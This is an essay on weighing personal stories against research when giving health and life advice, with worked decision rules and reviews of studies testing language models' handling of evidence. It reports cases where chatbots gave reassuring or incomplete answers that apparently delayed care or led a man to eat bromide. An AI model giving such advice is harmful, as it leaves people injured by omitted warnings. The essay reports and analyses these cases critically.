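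In the 1955 edition of his bestselling book, the paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs. In 1956 he recommended the front. He later explained that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might get a flattened head. Other writers thought that front sleeping reduced wind or made breathing easier. Nobody had checked whether babies on their fronts were less likely to die, though these reasons sounded sensible and flattened heads are a real drawback of back sleeping. An early warning came in 1944, when the New York pathologist Harold Abramson reported that two-thirds of the babies in his records who had suffocated were face down, although most babies then slept in other positions. A critic dismissed this after covering babies' faces with blankets and finding that they still had enough oxygen.

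Like the fires from the electrician's shortcut, these deaths were too rare for one person's experience to reveal the mistake. Suppose SIDS kills 1 in 1,000 babies who sleep on their backs and 3 in 1,000 who sleep on their fronts. A doctor who has cared for 500 front sleepers has a 33% chance of having seen exactly one death. If front sleeping were as safe as back sleeping, the chance would be 30%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so a doctor who had seen one death would have learned almost nothing from it about whether front sleeping is more dangerous.

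Researchers could learn more by comparing babies who had died with babies who hadn't. Gilbert and colleagues combined the two such studies that existed by 1970 and found that the odds of SIDS were 2.93 times as high for front sleepers as for back sleepers (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). They estimate that a systematic review of the evidence available in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia.

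That estimate assumes people would have acted on evidence that was still fairly weak. The interval was wide, and the comparison between front sleeping and all other positions didn't become statistically significant until 1986. But changing a baby's position takes almost no effort or money, so even moderate evidence of a fatal risk would have justified new advice. When US parents began putting babies on their backs in the 1990s, SIDS deaths fell sharply, as Ding, Peng and colleagues (2024) note in *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants*.

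Bad advice can also make its own harm harder to detect. Gilbert and colleagues found that front sleeping was associated with about 3 times the odds of SIDS in studies from before the advice changed, and 7 times in later ones. They suggest that families whose babies were already at low risk were more likely to follow the advice of the time.

Suppose front sleeping triples a baby's risk of death, and babies in families that follow advice have half the underlying risk of other babies. If those families use the front position and everyone else uses the back, front sleepers will die only 3 × ½ = 1.5 times as often as back sleepers. If the advice is reversed and everyone switches, front sleepers will die 3 ÷ ½ = 6 times as often, though the true effect is still threefold. A popular parenting method can look good for the same reason if the parents who adopt it have children who would have done well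 anyway.

### Treatments that failed in trials

Professional experience has supported many other treatments that later failed in trials. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, looked for medical reversals, which are established practices that a trial finds to be no better than an earlier or lesser form of care. They sorted the trials as follows:

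| Trials | Number |
|---|---|
| All randomised trials of a medical practice | 3,017 |
| Trials of new practices | 1,373 |
| Trials of established practices with positive or inconclusive results | 1,229 |
| Possible reversals | 415 |
| Reversals left after removing 19 that systematic reviews contradicted | 396 |

Knee surgery shows how experience can mislead doctors. Surgeons in the United States trim a torn meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee, in an estimated 465,000 or more patients each year. In a 2013 trial by Jeffrey Katz and colleagues, patients with a torn meniscus and arthritis improved by an average of 20.9 points on a 100-point scale in the six months after being assigned to surgery. A surgeon would see that as success. But patients assigned to physiotherapy improved by 18.5 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. About a third of the physiotherapy group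 had surgery within those six months, so the trial supports trying physiotherapy first but doesn't show that surgery is useless.

The 396 reversals make up 13% of all the trials, but nearly half of the trials tested new practices, which couldn't count as reversals. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, the share is 24%. That share still doesn't measure how many established practices fail, because researchers don't pick practices to test at random. Suppose 100 of 1,000 established practices don't work. Researchers test 50 of these, because doctors already doubt them, and 150 of the 900 that work. Then 25% of the trials will find a failure, although only 10% of the practices fail.

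Journals may also prefer surprising results, and the share of reversals depends on the field. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, a similar count in cancer journals, found 64 reversals among 1,542 trials, or 4%.

Some of the 396 reversals may not be failures. In one trial, women offered yearly mammograms from about the age of 40 had 17% fewer breast cancer deaths than women who had usual care. The result was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase, so it did not rule out a worthwhile benefit. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals, or 53%. For the rest, either the reviews were inconclusive or Herrera-Perez and colleagues found no review. The list gives an advisor reason to check a particular treatment, but not to distrust doctors in general.

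### When stories persuade more than statistics

A story can persuade people even if it is weak evidence. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers that compared stories with statistics. Stories were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, and statistics were more persuasive when they were less so. People were more engaged when, for example, a threat was severe, the subject was health or the outcome affected them personally.

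So a frightened parent is likely to give a story the most weight when a mistake would do the most harm. The pattern may extend beyond health. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), another meta-analysis, found that stories increased people's sense of risk and their intention to act on environmental problems, while the effect of statistics depended more on the circumstances.

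People also remember stories better than statistics. In experiments by Thomas Graeber and colleagues, the effect of a statistic on people's beliefs faded by 73% within a day, compared with 32% for a story. So a parent who hears both a vaccine story and the Danish results may soon remember mainly the story. An advisor may do better to give the numbers and also explain why the story seemed convincing.

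### Warning signs

An advisor at the time could have noticed several problems before the decisive studies came out:

| Warning sign | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The person reporting a result could be producing it | Helpers who already knew the answer | Ask about something the helper hasn't seen |
| Two events tend to happen at the same age anyway | The MMR vaccine and the first signs of autism | Compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children |
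| The harm is too rare for one person to detect | Sudden death among babies on their fronts | Compare babies who died with babies who lived |
| Patients often improve with other care | Knee surgery | Assign patients to different treatments by chance |

The first check had been used long before 1990. In 1907 the German psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Hans was usually right only when the questioner knew the answer, because he was responding to tiny movements of the questioner's head. A dog owner whose pet seems to answer questions by pressing buttons can run the same test by having someone who doesn't know the answers ask the questions.

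A warning sign is a reason to check a claim, not to reject it. Late periods after COVID-19 vaccination could also have been coincidence, but the vaccine probably did cause a small delay. Until someone checks the claim, the advisor should consider what harm it could do if it is wrong. A mistaken belief about a dog's vocabulary does little harm, but acting on a false typed accusation can take a child from her family. So even a helper who is sure the words are the child's should have to pass the test before anyone acts on them.

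## Giving advice before the evidence is in

An advisor's belief about whether a remedy works should depend on the evidence, but its advice should also depend on how much the person could gain or lose. It can therefore suggest trying a remedy it doubts, or advise against one it thinks probably works.

Under GRADE, medical guideline panels rate the certainty of the evidence and then decide separately how strongly to recommend something. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains that a strong recommendation implies that nearly all fully informed people would choose the option, while a weak one implies that most would but a minority with different values would not. Panels shouldn't normally make strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence, but *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* describes five situations in which GRADE allows it, such as when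 a patient's life is at risk. Three of the five are reasons to advise against something.

### When is something worth trying?

A simple rule is to try something if:

p·B > q·H + C

Here p is the chance that it helps, B is the benefit if it does, q is the chance that it does harm, H is the size of that harm, and C is the money and trouble it takes. The person has to measure B, H and C in the same unit, for example by counting one good night's sleep as 1 point.

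Suppose an untested supplement would give someone ten extra good nights if it worked, so B = 10. It has a 1% chance of causing stomach trouble bad enough to cancel out ten good nights, so q·H = 0.1. Buying and taking it is as bad as losing half a good night, so C = 0.5. The supplement is worth trying if p is above (0.1 + 0.5)/10, or 6%. If one in ten supplements of this kind works, p is 10%, and an advisor could reasonably say, "This probably won't help, but it's worth a try." If a trial raised p to 50%, the advisor would be more hopeful but would still recommend trying it.

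Being able to stop early further reduces how likely a treatment must be to work before it is worth trying. Suppose a different supplement costs 0.5 points a month, does no harm, and brings 10 points of benefit over a year if it works. Committing to a full year costs 6 points, which is worthwhile only if p is above 60%. If someone can tell after a month whether it works, they spend 0.5 points on the first month and the other 5.5 only if it does. Trying it is then worthwhile if p × (10 − 5.5) is more than 0.5, so a chance of just over 11% is enough. Often people can't tell that easily, which is why a home trial with a fixed schedule is useful.

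Sellers can exploit the rule by exaggerating B, but p also depends on what they claim. If a tea is supposed to cure cancer, B might be a million points, and a one-in-a-million chance would seem to justify buying it. However, cures that dramatic are extremely rare, and doctors would probably have noticed this one, so the chance that the tea works may be far below one in a million.

Doctors have used a similar rule for decades. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces it to a 1975 paper by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who asked when a doctor should treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. Their answer was to treat if the probability of disease is above:

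1 / (1 + B/H)

In this version, B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 10%.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, object that the original model didn't explicitly include the patient's own values. They add a weight for how much the patient minds the harm of treatment compared with the illness. For a drug that prevents some future event, the patient should take it if their risk of that event is above:

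weight × risk of harm from the drug / share of events the drug prevents

For example, blood thinners prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. Suppose a drug prevents 80% of clots and causes a serious bleed in 2% of people. Someone who minds a bleed and a clot equally should take it if their risk of a clot is above 0.02/0.8, or 2.5%. Someone who minds a bleed four times as much as a clot should take it only if their risk is above 10%. Two people with a 5% risk could therefore make opposite choices and both be right.

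### Stopping an anti-seizure medicine

Suppose someone with epilepsy says that their tablets make them foggy, and that a person online felt wonderful after quitting. Clearing the fog would be worth 10 points to them, but the expected harm from seizures if they stopped is 50 points. Even if stopping were certain to clear the fog and had no other downside, they would lose more than they gained. More stories about clear heads can't change this, because they only affect how likely stopping is to clear the fog.

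A figure of 50 may be realistic. *The sense of stopping migraine prophylaxis* describes a Medical Research Council study of 1,013 people with epilepsy. Within two years, seizures had returned in 41% of those who stopped their medicine and 22% of those who continued. With this extra risk of 19 percentage points, q·H is 50 if a return of seizures is about 26 times as bad as the fog. Many people would think it at least that bad, since they can lose their driving licence or their job after a seizure. Some seizures don't stop without treatment, and *Mortality, and life expectancy in Epilepsy and Status epilepticus* puts the death rate in this emergency at between 4.6% and 39%, depending partly on its cause and the patient's age. Not taking medicine as directed is also a risk factor for sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to *Sudden unexpected infant death, sudden unexplained death in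 childhood*.

The figure would be different for someone who had gone many years without a seizure. One later study found no extra risk from stopping medication after five or more seizure-free years. Guidelines let patients and doctors consider stopping after two years without a seizure.

*Non‐discontinuation of antiseizure medication in seizure‐free patients with epilepsy* reports that 10% to 40% of patients mention side effects from these medicines unprompted, and 60% to 90% do so when they fill in a questionnaire. A lower dose or a different drug may be a better option if it clears the fog while still preventing seizures. The rule only compares one option with doing nothing, so an advisor should look for other options before applying it.

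### When a harmless remedy delays treatment

A remedy that is harmless in itself can still do harm if someone takes it instead of an effective treatment, and q·H should include that harm. Ayoade, Caturegli and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Complementary and Alternative Medicine in the Management of Breast Cancer*, compared the survival of more than two million women in the United States:

| Treatment | Women | Alive after five years | Adjusted death rate, relative to standard treatment |
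|---|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment only | 2,106,665 | 85.4% | 1 |
| Standard and alternative | 568 | 81.2% | 1.45 |
| Alternative only | 273 | 60.1% | 3.67 |
| None | 49,713 | 47.8% | 3.53 |

The last column shows results adjusted for age, cancer stage, other illnesses and several other factors. After adjustment, women who used only alternative medicine did about as badly as women who had no treatment, which suggests that most of the harm came from going without standard treatment. The study was observational, and cancer stage was missing for about a third of the alternative-only group, so the exact figures are uncertain.

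Women who combined other remedies with standard treatment may have done worse because they skipped parts of the standard treatment. Among those with stage I cancer, 35% had radiotherapy, compared with 62% of women who used standard treatment only. So if someone asks whether they can drink a herbal tea during cancer treatment, an advisor should ask whether they plan to skip any of that treatment and what is in the tea. *Association between complementary and alternative medicine use and prolonged time* (Chotipanich, Sooksrisawat and Jittiworapan, 2019) found that 45% of 426 patients at a Thai cancer hospital used such remedies, and that about a third of the products were unlabelled herbs that nobody could identify.

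Reassurance can also delay treatment. OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) describes a 37-year-old man in Ireland who asked ChatGPT about a sore throat. ChatGPT told him that cancer was unlikely, and he put off seeing a doctor. Months later he learned that he had late-stage oesophageal cancer. Seeing a doctor was still worthwhile even if cancer was unlikely, as it may well have been given what he had described. If the chance of cancer is 1 in 1,000, finding it early is worth 10,000 points and the downsides of a visit amount to 5, then the expected benefit, p·B, is 10 points. That is more than 5, so he should go. An advisor could say, "It's very unlikely to be cancer, but see a doctor if it hasn't cleared up in three weeks, or sooner if you have trouble swallowing."

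Advice about when to get help is only useful if it gets people help in time. Quartz (2026) reported on a lawsuit in which a man who had months of dizziness alleges that ChatGPT told him to rest in a recliner and that he would need a doctor only after eight to ten more episodes. He ended up in intensive care with a massive blood clot in his lungs.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had read that table salt, which is sodium chloride, was bad for him. He found advice only on cutting down on sodium, so he experimented with cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He then went to an emergency department, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to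 escape, and doctors held him under a psychiatric order. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre; the top of the normal range is 7.3 mg. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

The blood test leaves little doubt that bromide made him ill. ChatGPT's part in it is less certain, because his doctors never saw the conversation. He remembered reading that bromide can replace chloride, which may be true in cleaning products. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer contained a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

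The rule failed at the q·H step. There was little research on chloride-free diets, but plenty was known about bromide. In 1871 a note called *Bromide of Sodium* recommended mixing it into food in place of salt to treat epilepsy. By the early twentieth century, bromide may have caused up to 8% of psychiatric admissions, and US regulators later removed it from medicines. *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide* describes babies who developed skin damage and other problems at lower blood bromide levels than the man's. Anyone who had looked up the harms of eating bromide would have found enough reason not to eat it.

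The expected benefit, p·B, was also close to zero, because the health warnings about salt concern sodium, which sodium bromide also contains. If ChatGPT had asked the man what he wanted to use the sodium bromide for, he could have said that he meant to eat it. He also had no plan for when to stop. Before he was admitted, he had noticed fatigue, insomnia, acne, thirst and slight unsteadiness. Deciding in advance to stop at the first new symptom might have kept him out of hospital.

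ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) put the man's question to four current chatbots. None repeated the mistake, but Illingworth found that their answers to this and other common health questions left things out.

### Two model answers

A good answer should say what is known, what people report and how sure the advisor is. It should also suggest a cheap test and say when to stop or get help. To the person whose epilepsy tablets make them foggy, an advisor could say:

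> "Please don't stop taking them on your own, because that can bring on dangerous seizures. In one large study, seizures came back within two years in 41% of people who stopped and 22% of those who carried on. Your fog is real, and the tablets could easily be causing it. The people who felt great after quitting are probably telling the truth, but people whose seizures came back may be less likely to post. I'm very sure that you shouldn't stop suddenly, and much less sure that the tablets are to blame. Book an appointment with your epilepsy doctor or nurse now. Until then, keep taking the tablets and write down when you take them, how you slept and when the fog is worst. That should help them decide whether to change the dose or the drug. Get medical help straight away if you have a seizure, a new rash or thoughts of harming yourself. If a seizure lasts more than five minutes, someone should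 call an ambulance."

A non-medical question can also have high stakes. Suppose someone who gardens for friends at weekends has read dozens of cheerful posts by people who left office jobs to become gardeners, and asks whether to do the same. There is some research on such decisions. In *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt describes an experiment in which people who couldn't make up their minds tossed a coin. For important decisions, such as whether to quit a job, people whose coin told them to make the change were happier six months later than people whose coin told them not to. An advisor could say:

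> "I don't know of any research on office workers who become gardeners. In one experiment, people who were torn over a big decision were happier, on average, if a coin toss came up in favour of making the change. That's a mild reason to be bold, but they volunteered for the experiment and may not be much like you. The posts you've read are useful for practical details, such as how people earn money in winter, but they don't show how many gardeners gave up, because those people have less reason to post. I think you'd probably enjoy the work, since you already do it for fun, but I have very little idea whether it would pay enough. You can find out without resigning. If your contract allows it, you could take on four paying customers at weekends until autumn, and record your hours and what you earn after expenses. It would help to decide now how much you'd need to make. I'd suggest stopping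 if you start to dread the weekends, or if you've spent the money you set aside for this. If you have debts or children to support, I'd suggest seeing a financial adviser before you hand in your notice."

The gardener can test the change on a small scale, but the person with epilepsy can't do that safely, so they test by keeping notes while continuing the treatment.

An answer that includes both research and experience saves people from looking for each separately. When Bali and colleagues watched five patients browse health forums, even those who said they preferred scientific information stayed in the forum and didn't look up studies.

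### When one advisor answers millions

More than 40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health information, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026). Suppose a supplement damages the liver of one user in 10,000, and nobody knows this yet. A doctor who recommends it to 200 patients will probably never see the harm, but an AI advisor that recommends it to 10 million people will harm about 1,000 of them.

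The rule still gives each of those people the same answer, because the odds for any one person haven't changed. But checking q becomes far more valuable, since an hour spent looking for reports of liver damage is much easier to justify for 10 million people than for one. Mistakes also become harder to notice. When doctors disagree about a supplement, researchers can compare their patients, but they have no comparison group if everyone follows the same advice.

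Asking a second AI advisor may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the earlier formula for overlapping reports, three such models are worth only about 1.2 independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of a single model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and were no more accurate together than one. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make similar mistakes.

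Some of this overlap would exist even if the models reasoned differently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that many models get the same questions wrong because those questions are hard, so the amount of excess agreement depends on the baseline used for comparison. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common. The 0.77 figure therefore probably exaggerates how much the models reason alike. A person who wants an independent check would still do better to ask someone with different information, such as a pharmacist who can see their prescriptions.

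An advisor can also shape the reports it later learns from. In the earlier example of a useless remedy for back pain, 10,000 people tried it and produced 100 favourable posts and 40 unfavourable ones. If an AI advisor recommends it and a million people try it, there will be 10,000 favourable posts and 4,000 unfavourable ones. The remedy will then look a hundred times as popular, though nobody will have learned anything new about it. If the recommendation also raises people's expectations, so that 30% report improvement instead of 20%, the favourable share rises from 71% to 81%. A later model trained on these posts could recommend the remedy more confidently as a result.

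Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) explain in *The social consequences of AI delegation* why this is hard to fix. Developers can try to remove AI-written text from their training data, but people wrote these posts themselves, about their own experiences. It would help to know which posters got the idea from an AI. When two remedies look equally good, an advisor could also openly suggest one to some people and the other to the rest, which would preserve some variety and let the remedies be compared.

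Nobody knows how strong this loop is. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that it will eventually lead people to converge on false beliefs, but its real-world evidence shows only that the loop exists. Spiro looked for signs that AI had influenced the human forecasters on Metaculus and found no significant effect. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so this null result is very weak evidence against such an effect. Metaculus forecasters are also more accurate than the models were, so they have less reason than most people to copy the models.

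### How cautious should an advisor be?

An AI advisor has good reasons to be cautious. It can't examine a rash, and people may leave out the most important fact because they don't know that it matters. Some mistakes also can't be undone.

But general warnings are a poor form of caution. *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that when Live Science asked OpenAI about the bromide case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which tell users not to rely on its output as their only source of truth. Those terms apply to every answer, so they can't help anyone tell good answers from dangerous ones. A specific warning, such as "Bromide is poisonous if you keep eating it", would have been far more useful. Similarly, if an advisor says "see a doctor" about every symptom, people can't tell which symptoms are urgent.

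Saying too little can also do serious harm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a test of medical AI that uses real questions doctors had sent to specialists and includes the harm of doing nothing as a comparison. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), AI recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The proportion may differ for questions from the public, but an advisor that simply said less would probably make more errors of this kind, and people who can't reach or afford a professional would suffer most.

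An advisor should become more cautious as the expected harm rises, regardless of how much evidence there is. A thoroughly tested drug may need several warnings, even though an untested way to fold shirts needs none.

A cautious advisor should also let people make their own choices. The probabilities p and q don't depend on what anyone wants, so an advisor should correct a user who gets them wrong. But the user is usually the best judge of B, H and C. Among people with epilepsy who are good candidates for stopping their medicine, only 26% to 45% decide to stop, and either choice can be reasonable. An advisor that thinks someone is choosing badly should explain why, and help them reduce the risk if they go ahead.

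A person's own values should carry less weight when someone else could be harmed. Someone who stops taking anti-seizure medicine after a careful talk with their doctor may accept the risk of another seizure, but a seizure while driving could hurt people who haven't accepted that risk. An advisor should therefore tell the person to find out when they can safely and legally drive.

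## How current AI systems weigh experience and research

A good advisor has to give studies and personal reports the right weight, notice when a study is weak, and say how sure it is. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities one at a time, and more often with studies than with personal reports.

### Which kinds of evidence do models prefer?

Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, tested eight models in March and April 2026 with a set of questions called PRISM. Each question about evidence set two of ten kinds against each other, such as controlled experiments against lived experience, and the model had to choose one. The 14,175 questions per model covered seven fields, including medicine, law, education and counselling, with different stakes and deadlines. A model with no preferences would choose each kind of evidence in 50% of the questions where it appeared.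 These are the three kinds that each model chose most often:

| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Lived experience, 77.0% | Signs and patterns, 75.8% | Individual cases, 62.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Signs and patterns, 72.4% | Experiments, 70.4% | Systematic reviews, 65.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Lite | Signs and patterns, 74.5% | Experiments, 68.1% | Systematic reviews, 58.7% |
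| Gemma 4 31B | Signs and patterns, 72.9% | Systematic reviews, 70.3% | Experiments, 70.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Signs and patterns, 71.2% | Experiments, 67.0% | Systematic reviews, 62.6% |
| Mimo V2 Flash | Experiments, 77.6% | Systematic reviews, 75.9% | Signs and patterns, 64.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Experiments, 87.1% | Systematic reviews, 85.4% | Mechanisms, 64.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Systematic reviews, 96.9% | Experiments, 87.2% | Observational studies, 60.5% |

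Lee puts Claude, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen together in a "pattern-experiential" group. But only Claude had lived experience among its top three types of evidence, while the other seven models all had both experiments and systematic reviews there. Claude also differed from the others on a parallel set of questions about which sources to trust. It most often chose the people directly affected (85.2%), while six of the others most often chose government regulators and DeepSeek chose international bodies.

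All eight models chose popular consensus least often, from 0.3% of the time for Grok to 10.6% for Claude. This may not reflect a bias against common practice, because Lee defined popular consensus as public opinion and crowdsourced judgements, which include the views of people who have never tried the thing in question. Common practice, such as what bakers agree on about dough, comes from people with direct experience.

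PRISM's main weakness is that the models wrote their own dilemmas. The prompt gave the field, the stakes and the two kinds of evidence, and the model made up a situation to fit. If Claude wrote about a patient deciding whether a treatment was bearable, and GPT-5 Nano wrote about a hospital deciding which drug prevents more deaths, both could have chosen sensibly even if they chose differently. Lee acknowledges that a model might write dilemmas that favour its usual choice.

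It is also unclear how stable the preferences are. Lee had each model write five versions of every dilemma, but published consistency scores only for a separate set of questions about values. On those questions, all five choices matched in 57% to 69% of cases, roughly what one would expect if a model made its usual choice 90% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 59%). With only two options, at least three of the five choices must match even if a model chooses at random. Lee's finding that at least three always matched therefore doesn't confirm that the models have genuine preferences, as Lee claims it does.

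Most of the models were small, cheap versions, so the results may not hold for the larger models from the same companies. Outsiders also can't easily check the results, because Lee runs the organisation that carries out the tests and it doesn't publish the scenarios.

Even if the figures are right, a forced choice shows which evidence a model prefers but not by how much. Neither extreme is clearly better. An advisor should prefer the trial when someone asks whether magnesium works, and the experience of people who have had a treatment when someone asks what it's like. An overall score of 77% or 97% doesn't show whether the model can distinguish between those questions.

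### Do models notice weak studies?

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested how well models judge studies they are given. Their test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews about whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The researchers gave 24 models the studies the reviewers had relied on, in full where the text was freely available and otherwise as abstracts. The models had to choose "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

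The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. Models did best when the reviewers had found a difference between treatments, and worst when the reviewers were uncertain. They rarely answered "uncertain effect", and often confused it with "no difference". Altman and Bland criticised the same confusion in medical journals thirty years earlier.

One question concerned a school trial that compared daily COVID-19 tests with ten days of isolation for pupils and staff who had contact with a case. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain, partly because many schools had no test data for staff and the range of plausible effects was wide. All 24 models got this wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing a result that was compatible with anything from a quarter fewer infections to a fifth more. That result also covered only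 infections with symptoms, while the question was about all infections.

Every model also missed a question about whether methylphenidate reduces fatigue more than a placebo does. In the one relevant trial, of people with Parkinson's disease, fatigue fell significantly on the drug but not on placebo. DeepSeek V3 concluded from this that the drug worked better, whereas the reviewers had found no difference. The model's conclusion doesn't follow, because a fall of, for example, 6 points on the drug could be significant and a fall of 5 on placebo not, even though the two are almost the same.

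When reviewers wrote that there was "no significant difference", MedEvidence's answer key recorded "no difference". A model that answered "uncertain effect" about a small, inconclusive trial could therefore be marked wrong for giving the better answer. This can't explain most of the errors, though, since the models hardly ever answered "uncertain effect".

The models also did better when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain, and when the individual studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of the questions where every study supported the review's conclusion, and on 41% of those where none did. Part of that gap is circular, because the researchers used DeepSeek V3 to decide which conclusion each study supported.

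Polzak and colleagues tested whether telling the models about levels of evidence would help. Their prompt asked the model to summarise each study's design and participants, grade the study using a table that ranked study designs, and then answer. The five weakest models improved, but several of the best got worse, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy dropped by nearly 20%. The models answered from their own summaries, which may have left out important details. A table that ranks study designs also can't show that about a fifth of the schools in a particular trial had no test data for staff.

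Extra medical training did not help, and models designed to reason before answering did not consistently beat other models. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### Can models say how strong the evidence is?

A model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while reading) might reflect that a claim is poorly supported even when its answer doesn't mention this. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested this in 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Each model read thousands of one-sentence medical claims whose supporting evidence had been graded high, moderate, low or very low. The study used a simple statistical classifier to predict the grade from the model's internal activity, and separately asked the model to state the grade.

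The classifier was correct about 47% of the time. The models' stated grades were correct about 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing at random among the four grades. Six of the 22 models gave no usable grades when asked without examples.

Nearly half of the test claims (48.5%) had the grade "low", so someone who answered "low" every time would have beaten the classifier. It is fairer to compare how closely each set of grades follows the true order from very low to high. The correlation was about 0.34 for the classifier and −0.03 for the models' stated grades, so the models' internal activity contained some information about the strength of the evidence that their answers lacked.

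Most of that information was about wording. A second classifier, which used no language model and only counted words and groups of letters, predicted the grades better than the first. Combining the two worked worse than using the second alone. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the first classifier on claims from two grading systems and tested it on a third, it did no better than chance. It had apparently learned how particular databases phrase their claims and very little about what makes evidence strong.

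The task may also have been close to impossible. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of single trials, and the grade depended on how a trial's risk of bias compared with that of other trials in the database. The models received only a sentence about what the trial had found. A sentence saying that a drug reduced pain doesn't show whether the trial was well run, so a model couldn't tell unless it already had information about the trial. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust the grade a small model attaches to a bare claim, but much weaker evidence about whether a model can grade a study it has read.

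### Do models change their minds by the right amount?

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested how closely language models, including the recent Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, follow Bayes' rule. The researchers give a model a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in one type of cancer cell, and then up to 16 results from related experiments. The model estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers already know whether it is, because someone has run the experiment that tests it directly.

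Given one true and one false hypothesis, both models would give the true one a higher probability about three times in four. But the probabilities themselves were poor. Neither model had a significantly better Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), than the 0.25 someone would get by always answering 50%.

The models mostly stated probabilities that were too low. This may be less of a fault than it seems, because Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that exactly half were true, whereas most guesses about a particular drug and gene are wrong. Starting from a low probability is therefore reasonable in general but makes a model look underconfident on this test. When the researchers told the models to start from 50%, the probabilities improved a little, but the models got worse at distinguishing true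 hypotheses from false ones.

How far a model shifts its estimate after each result doesn't depend on where the estimate started. On average, every model raised its estimate after supporting results and lowered it after contrary ones, and inconclusive results made little difference. But all the models overreacted. The worst was a small open model that answered without reasoning first. When it multiplied its odds by 10, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only about 1.35. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less.

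The biologists who helped design the test said that a result from a different drug that works in the same way should count for a lot, but every model gave such results too little weight. Some models also gave more weight to whatever came first.

These experiments contained no anecdotes, so they don't show how the same models respond to a friend's story. If a model overreacted to stories, the error could be large. In the magnesium example, the friend's success had a likelihood ratio of at most 1.6, which raises a probability of 50% to at most 62%. A model that squared the 1.6 would use 2.56 and reach 72%. After three such stories it would reach 94%, while the correct figure would be at most 80%, even if the stories were fully independent.

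In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models tended to follow the page most relevant to the question, and it made little difference whether the page cited research or had a neutral tone. A forum post that closely matches a user's question could therefore count for more than a trial report that uses technical terms. The models tested are old by now, but the everyday language people use with AI advisors still differs from the jargon in research.

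### How good is the advice people get?

An audit in the journal BMJ Open found that half of chatbots' answers to health questions were "problematic". According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers put 50 questions to each of Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. The journal published the results in April 2026, but the answers date from February 2025.

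CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that raters judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic and 19.6%, or 49 answers, highly problematic. Forty of those 49 were answers to open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. People have plenty of experience with the last two, and research on them is often thin, though they also attract a lot of confident nonsense online. The chatbots gave few caveats and refused only two questions.

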